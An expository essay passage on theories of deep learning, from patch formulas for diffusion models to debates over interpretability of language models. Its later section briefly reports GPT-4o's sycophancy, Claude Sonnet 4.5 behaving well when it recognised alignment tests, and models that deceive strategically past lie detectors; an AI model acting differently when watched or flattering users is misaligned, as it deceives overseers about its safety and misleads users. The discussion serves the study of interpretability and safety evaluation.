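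The formula doesn't fix the size of the patches, so Kamb and Ganguli measured it. At each noise level, they tried a range of sizes on separate runs and kept the size that made the formula's predictions best match the trained network's. The patches start large and shrink to three by three pixels by the end. Patch size is the only quantity they took from the trained networks. With 20 steps, that is at most 20 whole numbers, far too few to encode the pictures.

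They scored each prediction with r², which is 1 if the formula accounts for all the variation among the pixels of the network's picture. The table compares the median score over the 100 samples with the score of the perfect denoiser, which outputs a training image.

| Images | ResNet: patch formula | ResNet: perfect denoiser | U-Net: patch formula | U-Net: perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
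| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The second and fourth columns of scores show how high r² can be for a wrong picture. Two pictures of different shirts on a black background match at most pixels. The improvement from 0.80 to 0.93 for clothing is therefore less impressive than it looks, while the improvement from 0.42 to 0.95 for photographs is very large. A predicted picture can also have a high r² and still get fine detail wrong, because large areas of light and dark account for most of the variation.

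Kamb and Ganguli made two choices that slightly raised the formula's scores. For the U-Net trained on faces, they report the version of the formula that compares patches only with training patches from the same position, which scored 0.90, while the other version scored 0.85. This is sensible because eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every picture and a U-Net can infer a pixel's position. They also ran the networks for 150 steps but the formula for only 20. When the networks ran for 20 steps, the scores fell to 0.90–0.94 for the ResNets and 0.81–0.91 for the U-Nets. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the drop.

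The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often produced the same ones from the same noise. The formula also gives a reason for these mistakes. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture becomes a leg can't depend on how many legs are elsewhere.

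In another test, Kamb and Ganguli changed the networks themselves. They trained ResNets in which the left edge of the image joins the right and the top joins the bottom, which removes the information about borders. The formula without its correction for edges correctly predicted that the digits would become more like textures. Its median r² was 0.94 for photographs and 0.77 for digits, compared with 0.15 for the perfect denoiser on digits.

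### Where the locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the architecture. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that locality comes from the training images instead. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours and distant ones are much less alike, so a good denoiser relies little on distant pixels, whatever its design.

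They make this precise with the Wiener filter, which is the best denoiser that only computes weighted sums. It splits the image into the principal components of the training images and multiplies each one by

v / (v + s²)

where v is the variance of the component. Strong components pass through almost unchanged, and the filter suppresses those weaker than the noise.

Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Their sum and difference give components with variances of 1.5 and 0.5. At a noise level of 1, the filter multiplies these components by 0.6 and 0.33, so the guess for the first pixel is 0.47 times its own value plus 0.13 times its neighbour's. At a noise level of 0.1, the weights on the two pixels are 0.987 and 0.006. The guess depends less on other pixels as the noise falls, a pattern that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure.

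By this reasoning, training on the images (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) would not itself make a network local. The two pixels in each image are equal, so the Wiener filter gives both pixels the same weight at every noise level. Kamb and Ganguli likewise say that a sufficiently flexible model trained on only a black image and a white image would generate just those two. Their small examples show the effects of locality but don't explain why a network would be local.

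Lukoianov and colleagues give three pieces of evidence from trained networks. A diffusion transformer, in which any part of the image can influence any other, became local on CIFAR-10 in much the same way as a U-Net. On a collection of centred faces, a U-Net's guess for a pixel near one eye depended on a complicated, spread-out region, quite different from the region for a pixel near the centre. In the most convincing experiment, they added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every image in CIFAR-10 and trained a new U-Net. Its guess for a pixel depended on a W-shaped region across the picture, although the network was still convolutional.

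So the design of a U-Net doesn't force it to be local, whereas the eight-layer ResNet can't use pixels outside its 17-by-17 patch, whatever data it is trained on. In the revised abstract of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture plays some role, mainly by capturing the locality already present in the data. Kamb and Ganguli's derivation still holds despite this criticism, because it works for patches of any shape, regardless of what determines the shape.

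The formula does worse in the new tests of accuracy. Lukoianov and colleagues compared several methods on another U-Net, again without attention layers. One was a patch formula that Matthew Niedoba and colleagues developed at about the same time as Kamb and Ganguli developed theirs. It allows patches to have irregular shapes, which are measured from a trained network, and compares them only with training patches in the same position. Lukoianov and colleagues also tested their own formula, which calculates the shape of each patch from the Wiener filter and so needs no measurements from the network, though they had to choose a cutoff. The table gives the average r² over 128 pictures.

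| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Part of the gap between 0.30 for photographs and 0.90 probably comes from the measure. Lukoianov and colleagues use the coefficient of determination, which penalises a picture for being too bright overall. If the true pixels are 1, 2 and 3 and the prediction is 2, 3 and 4, the coefficient is −0.5. Kamb and Ganguli label their scores as correlations, and a squared correlation would give the same prediction a 1. The networks also differed. Kamb and Ganguli left out normalization layers, which can carry information across the whole image, while Lukoianov and colleagues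 used a standard published design and only ten steps. The published figures don't show how much each difference matters, so for now the scores above 0.9 are good evidence about the networks that Kamb and Ganguli trained but weaker evidence about convolutional diffusion models in general.

The last row of the table helps explain why a formula without weights can work. Two diffusion networks that start from different random weights turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, so most of the picture must depend on what the networks have in common, which is the data and the design. The network that learned modular addition was less predictable in this respect, because the frequencies it used depended partly on its starting weights. On handwritten digits, the second diffusion network scores 0.97 and the best formula only 0.49, so the two diffusion networks have learned something in common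 that none of the formulas captures.

### Tracing a picture to its training images

According to the formula, every pixel of a finished picture is the centre of some training patch, so it seems possible to list each picture's sources. Such a list would interest artists whose work is in the training data, but Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, find that it often wouldn't mean much. They developed a way to remove training examples from a finished diffusion model without retraining it, and used it to examine many "what if" cases. When a model had enough training data, they could often leave out any one image, or everything by any one creator, without affecting a given picture.

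The two findings are compatible. If the two-pixel training set contains 1,000 copies of each image, the formula can still match each pixel to a particular copy, but deleting that copy doesn't change the picture because another takes its place. Credit and the effect of removal differed in the same way for saliency maps and for the fixed-kernel formula. The training images are still necessary as a group, since a model trained on none of them couldn't generate anything. Dai and Gifford's conclusion also depends on how closely their removal method approximates training without the example.

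Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measured the same dependence for whole training sets. They trained U-Nets on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images and estimated how much a generated image reveals about which training set its network had. Networks trained on few images copied them. Copying stopped near a critical number of images, which was higher for larger networks. Well beyond that number, the part of the dependence due to the choice of training images fell in inverse proportion to the number of images, so doubling the training set halved it. They fitted this law to smaller networks, and its prediction for a larger network trained on 250,000 images was within 7% of the measured value.

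A network trained on ten images copies them, and a network trained on enough images produces new pictures, but the patch formula doesn't predict how many images this takes. The formula can produce either result, since patches as large as the image give copies and small patches give mosaics. Kamb and Ganguli have to examine the trained network to find out which patch size applies.

### Length, and the meaning of a scene

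The patch formula fits on one line and holds for any starting noise. It makes predictions that can fail, and it correctly predicted the effect of changing how the networks treat borders. It is weaker on the condition that an explanatory equation should be shorter than the network. CIFAR-10 has about 51 million patches, cut from images that contain 154 million numbers, whereas the main layers of the ResNet have about 3.5 million weights. However, the training images are conditions of the case rather than part of the law. A person can also reason with the law without doing the sum, as the explanation of three-legged trousers shows, but can't work out a whole picture by hand.

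Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, make the same complaint about the sum over patches and replace it with an equation that has only a few adjustable numbers. They borrow a method that physicists use to describe large-scale behaviour without tracking small-scale detail. Let φ be the suitably rescaled value of the picture at each point. Near the start of the process, and for data with certain symmetries, its rate of change is

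g₃∇²φ + g₇φ³

where g₃ and g₇ are numbers that depend on the data. The first term spreads values to neighbouring points, as heat spreads through a metal plate. Many other terms are possible, but they fade at long distances. If we look at the picture on a scale ten times larger, averaging makes φ ten times smaller, and both of these terms shrink by a factor of 1,000. A term such as φ⁵ shrinks by 100,000, so we can ignore it.

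With this equation, Neogi and Iqbal predict how the statistical dependence between two distant pixels grows as a picture forms. The prediction agreed with small trained networks on a grid of +1s and −1s and on handwritten digits. The equation is far shorter than the patch formula, but to keep it short, Neogi and Iqbal had to give up predicting individual pictures, including which digit will appear. Simon and colleagues recommend a similar tradeoff for theories of training.

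None of these equations has a term for a leg, a dog or a face. Kamb and Ganguli saw the consequences when they tried their formula on a publicly available U-Net with self-attention, which lets every part of the image influence every other part. They reused the patch sizes from the CIFAR-10 ResNet instead of measuring new ones for this network. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. This is surprisingly good for a local formula applied to a network that isn't local.

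The pictures are more informative than the score. Some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the formula's and closely matched them. Others showed a recognisable object where the formula had produced something quite different. In the largest group, the two pictures had similar colours and shapes in similar places, but the network's picture had a definite object where the formula's had only part of a mosaic, and often a smoother background. For example, the formula predicts roughly where a brown shape will appear against a green area, but not the details that make the shape a horse. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention makes the pictures coherent, but they don't have an equation for how.

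## Whether such laws can reach large language models

Kamb and Ganguli could often predict a brown shape against a green area, but not that the shape would be a horse. Most of what people want to know about large language models is more like the part they couldn't predict, such as why a model gave bad advice or whether it would lie to its users. Nobody has an equation shorter than the model itself that answers such questions. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could find one, and about whether safety work needs it.

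### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that a short account of a large model's inner workings probably doesn't exist. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. That is less than a kilobyte, or under a billionth of the size of the weights. They add that if somebody could compress a model's behaviour that far, engineers could probably shrink the model too, and it would never have needed so many weights.

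They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory of deep learning to succeed, similarly say that anyone who tries to write down a function of pixel values that tells dogs from cats will see why people invented deep learning.

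Part of this argument is clearly right. A model that knows the capital of every country has to store about 200 names. At eight letters each, they take up 1,600 bytes, which is already more than the paragraph allows. No law of learning could shorten the list much, because nothing else about France implies that its capital is called Paris.

But a law doesn't have to contain such facts. The equation of a pendulum doesn't specify the starting angle, which somebody has to measure, and the patch formula takes the training photographs as given. An equation for a language model could do the same with the training text. The whole derivation would be enormous, but the part a person has to understand might still be short.

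One explanation doesn't have to cover everything a model does, either. The formula for addition modulo 113 takes a few lines and accounts for nearly everything a small transformer does. (Here the supposedly absurd consequence is simply true, since a pocket calculator can do the same job with far less machinery.)

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to partial explanations because compression loses the unusual cases, where no simple rule works, and these are often the dangerous ones. It was easy to state where the two-unit network's rule, 2(x₁ + x₂), stops holding. Nobody knows how to do this for a rule about a language model, whose inputs are texts on any subject. This is a more serious difficulty than the number of terabytes, because a rule with unknown exceptions can't support a safety guarantee.

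Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. When they slightly changed the format of the task, the units accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott's other examples are weaker evidence. They say that saliency maps barely change when a network's layers are set to random values, but Adebayo and colleagues found this for guided backpropagation and not for the plain gradient.

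### Weather, organisms and minds

These arguments rest on a comparison with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should start from the high-level properties of AI models.

The comparison with meteorology is reasonable, but it doesn't count against laws. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, but they still use equations for pressure, temperature and wind. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to look for general rules at the level where a system is most regular. Their objection applies to accounts built up from single units and circuits, not to laws about larger-scale quantities.

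They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many units and then strengthen or weaken them, for example to make a model more honest. This method can be useful without being a law, but it would become more like one if researchers could predict how much a given change to a pattern would alter the model's answers.

Simon and colleagues respond to a similar objection by dividing the work among three sciences. Learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks, and mechanistic interpretability would be their biology. A psychology of networks would study their capabilities, personality and goals. They accept that the physics is too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. But they think it can still help the biologists check assumptions they usually take for granted, such as that a network represents each feature as a direction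 in its activations, or that only a few features matter for any one input. It could also explain how circuits form during training.

This concession weakens the theory less than one might expect, because a law can describe how a network learns a distinction without defining the distinction. In Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, the mode that separates animals from plants enters the equation as a single number, its strength. We can calculate from that number when the network will learn the mode, without a formula that defines an animal. To do the same for a language model, researchers would first have to find the corresponding patterns in ordinary text and measure them. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and they list it among their open problems.

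Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, treats the complexity objection as a challenge. He argues that a neural network should be much easier to understand than an organism, because it is a closed, deterministic system that people designed and built, and that biologists haven't given up on organisms. Full access to a network makes experiments easier, but it doesn't make the explanation short, as the forward equation shows. Language models are also less closed and deterministic in use than this description suggests, because they usually choose their words partly at random, hold long conversations and operate other software.

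He also defends theory against engineers who regard analysis as a luxury, writing that deep causal theories "always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products". "Always" is hard to defend. In one of his examples from AI, researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found better ways to do it, which helped models handle much longer texts. In another, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated phrases, led to better designs for another kind of network. These are good reasons to study networks closely, but the improvements came from examining particular mechanisms, not from a general law.

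### What a scaling law leaves out

Scaling laws are the most successful laws that anyone has found for large language models. Simon and colleagues describe them as power laws. If data and computation aren't holding the network back, the law for N weights has the form

L = a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are numbers that engineers fit to measurements. In the earlier example, where the loss fell by a fifth with every tenfold increase in weights, b is about 0.097.

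A language model's loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A fall in the loss from 2.0 to 1.6 means that a typical value of p has risen from 0.14 to 0.20. This says little about any particular token. Suppose a test contains only two:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first token | 1.0 | 0.1 |
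| Loss on the second token | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Average loss | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The law predicted the average perfectly, yet the larger model gives the second token a probability of 4.5%, down from 5.0%. If that token was the answer to a medical question, the larger model is slightly less likely to answer correctly.

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines b. Some theorists look for the answer in the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, others in the way features share space inside a network, and others in power laws within the tasks themselves. The architecture and the training method may matter too.

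### Susceptibilities

When physicists can't follow a material's parts individually, they can also measure its magnetic susceptibility, which is how strongly it responds to a weak magnetic field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) do something similar with a small language model. Instead of applying a field, they change the data slightly, for example by increasing the share of computer code. They then measure the response of one component at a time, usually an attention head, a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

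They treat the weights w as spread over many settings close to the trained ones, w*, with low-loss settings more probable:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the average loss, and n, β and γ control how tightly the weights cluster. Let φ be the rise in the average loss when only the chosen head's weights change. If a fraction h of the data comes from the new source, the head's susceptibility is

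χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the possible weights. Baker and colleagues prove in a few lines that

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L′ is the loss on the new data and Cov is the covariance. We can therefore find the response without retraining the network on different data. A program makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the two losses vary together.

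The formula also works for a single token, with that token's loss in place of L′. In a simplified example, half the changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1 and the other half don't change any loss. The table shows the result for three tokens.

| Change in the token's loss when the average loss rises by 0.1 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| +0.3 | −0.005 |
| +0.05 | +0.00125 |
| −0.1 | +0.005 |

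For the token in the top row, φ is 0.1 and L′ − L is 0.2 in half the cases, so the covariance is ½ · 0.1 · 0.2 − 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.005.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token. The middle row shows that "suppresses" can be too strong. Disturbing the head makes this token less likely, so the head does help to predict it, only less than it helps on average. (They subtract each head's average before they interpret the signs, which has the same effect.)

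They applied the method to a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads each. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each layer's susceptibilities. The largest pattern accounts for 95.3% of the variation in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. It is much the same for every head, and mostly separates tokens that begin words from tokens that end them.

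The next pattern accounts for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it is more informative. Earlier researchers had identified five heads that form an induction circuit, by switching heads off. If "Prior Art" has already appeared in a text and "Prior" appears again, this circuit predicts "Art". The pattern is positive for those five heads and negative for the other eleven. Random signs would divide the heads this way about once in 16,000 attempts. Baker and colleagues found the same division in all four networks they trained from different starting points. A weaker pattern partly matched the heads known to handle closing brackets.

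These matches are impressive, but they are with circuits that people had already found. A harder test would be to predict an unknown circuit from the susceptibilities and then confirm it by switching off attention heads.

The covariance formula is rigorous, but the measurements are less secure, because the program that samples the weights has settings whose effects Baker and colleagues describe as poorly understood. A susceptibility is also more like a property of a material than a law of nature. Researchers have to measure it separately for every head of every network, as physicists do for iron and copper. It describes how a head would respond to slightly different data, but does not predict which word the model will produce next.

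*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. It maps 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities and finds clusters for hundreds of patterns, including sentence openings, mathematical notation and code. It also reports that the structure persists in models of other sizes. Pythia-14M fills about 56 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a one-terabyte model is nearly 18,000 times larger. Baker and colleagues don't expect major obstacles to studying larger models, but each component needs its own samples, so the computation required grows with the number of components.

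### Whether theory can keep up

Competent people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is comparatively recent, and that it has given theorists new phenomena to explain and quick ways to test their ideas. Physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the search, and major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These are good reasons not to conclude that the search will fail, but they aren't evidence that it will succeed, since people could have said much the same about a search that failed.

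Simon and colleagues also accept that current theory deals with very primitive systems compared with language models, and that building up to them will take considerable time. In the meantime, they expect theories of isolated parts to be useful. For example, engineers can already use the rules for scaling the step size with width without an equation for a model's answers.

Another problem is that careful mathematics is slow. Mathematicians have to find a precise statement worth proving before they can prove it, and engineers may change their designs in the meantime. Informal observations accumulate much faster, so mathematicians can end up adding rigour to what people already know or building a narrow model of a single phenomenon.

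The mathematics most useful to physicists was often developed for its own sake. Pure mathematicians worked out much of the theory of continuous symmetries this way, and physicists relied on it to describe and predict the natural world. A general mathematics of neural networks might also prove useful, if trained networks are regular enough for one to exist.

AI systems may now change the pace of progress. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

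Faster proofs would speed up only part of the work. Researchers would still have to choose the right assumptions and test them on real networks, as with the computer-checked theorems of *The Attribution Impossibility*.

Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from waiting for AI to understand itself. They add that people need a theory they can read if they want to oversee AI systems. A correct theory that is too long for anyone to follow would be about as much help to them as the forward equation is now.

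### Working without laws

Even some defenders of theory admit that it has done little for safety so far. Potts cites an episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit inside the model. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

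Later in 2025, one such test failed. Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about the model's internals.

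This is the leading example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In it, the company's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda (2025) describes the same change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He was the first author of the study that found the trigonometric formula for modular addition, so he knows what the ambitious approach can achieve.

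The team now chooses a practical goal and then a "proxy task", a test on current models that shows progress toward that goal. It first tries simple methods, such as rewording a prompt, and develops new ones only if those fail.

Google DeepMind researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, often measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a network's activations. The error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a smaller error would allow them to do. The researchers learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers based on autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved mostly false. Autoencoders did help people discover things they hadn't thought to look for, but the team decided they didn't help enough to justify the field's investment.

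Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who stresses that the opinion is his own, argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from a few printed messages. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. If people know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know when it will stop working.

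In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. However, they do this by training new models with very few connections rather than by interpreting existing ones. Gao guesses that the method could extend to existing models.

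A reader commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that full human understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer. Gross's compact proofs ran into a similar difficulty with small, unexplained terms. The reader also thought it unclear how ambitious researchers would differ from pragmatic ones if they settled for less than certainty.

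### What would count as failure

The two camps agree on more than their names suggest. Google DeepMind accepts that a proxy task can be about understanding, provided that researchers derive a prediction from their explanation and test it. The formula for modular addition would meet this standard because it predicted which frequencies the network needed. The camps disagree mainly about research that can't yet offer such a test. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years and is sceptical of basic science without clear milestones, but Newton could hardly have named a practical task for mechanics before he had the theory.

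Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, fears that a better score will become the only recognised form of progress. Researchers who study a model's internals need extra resources, yet they have to compete with people who only adjust prompts or training data. The work that survives may be whatever outperforms those simpler methods, whether or not it taught anyone about the model.

Pragmatic researchers can at least say when a project has failed. The Google DeepMind team aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks, and moves on if it can't find a task on which the resulting insight helps. It is harder to say what would count as failure of the whole approach, because the team wants methods that will work on future models, which it can't test yet. It warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on current tests by catching models that openly plan to lie, but miss one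 that deceives strategically.

Gao proposes demanding measures of success for ambitious interpretability. One is to replace a network's activations with the values that an explanation predicts and check that the network works as well as before. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures that he and others can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. These let them measure progress, but Gao doesn't name a score or a date that would persuade him to stop, and he concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the dispute persists because the field has no agreed end goal.

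Gao thinks that good measures, pursued persistently, could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards. This milestone could serve as a test, because if the strongest measures still gave a model of that size a score of zero after many years of work, the same ambition would be hard to justify for larger models. The ten-year forecast by Simon and colleagues is easier to test. One of their ten problems is how to calculate the exponents of scaling laws in advance, so if engineers still have to measure those exponents in 2036, that part of the forecast will have failed.
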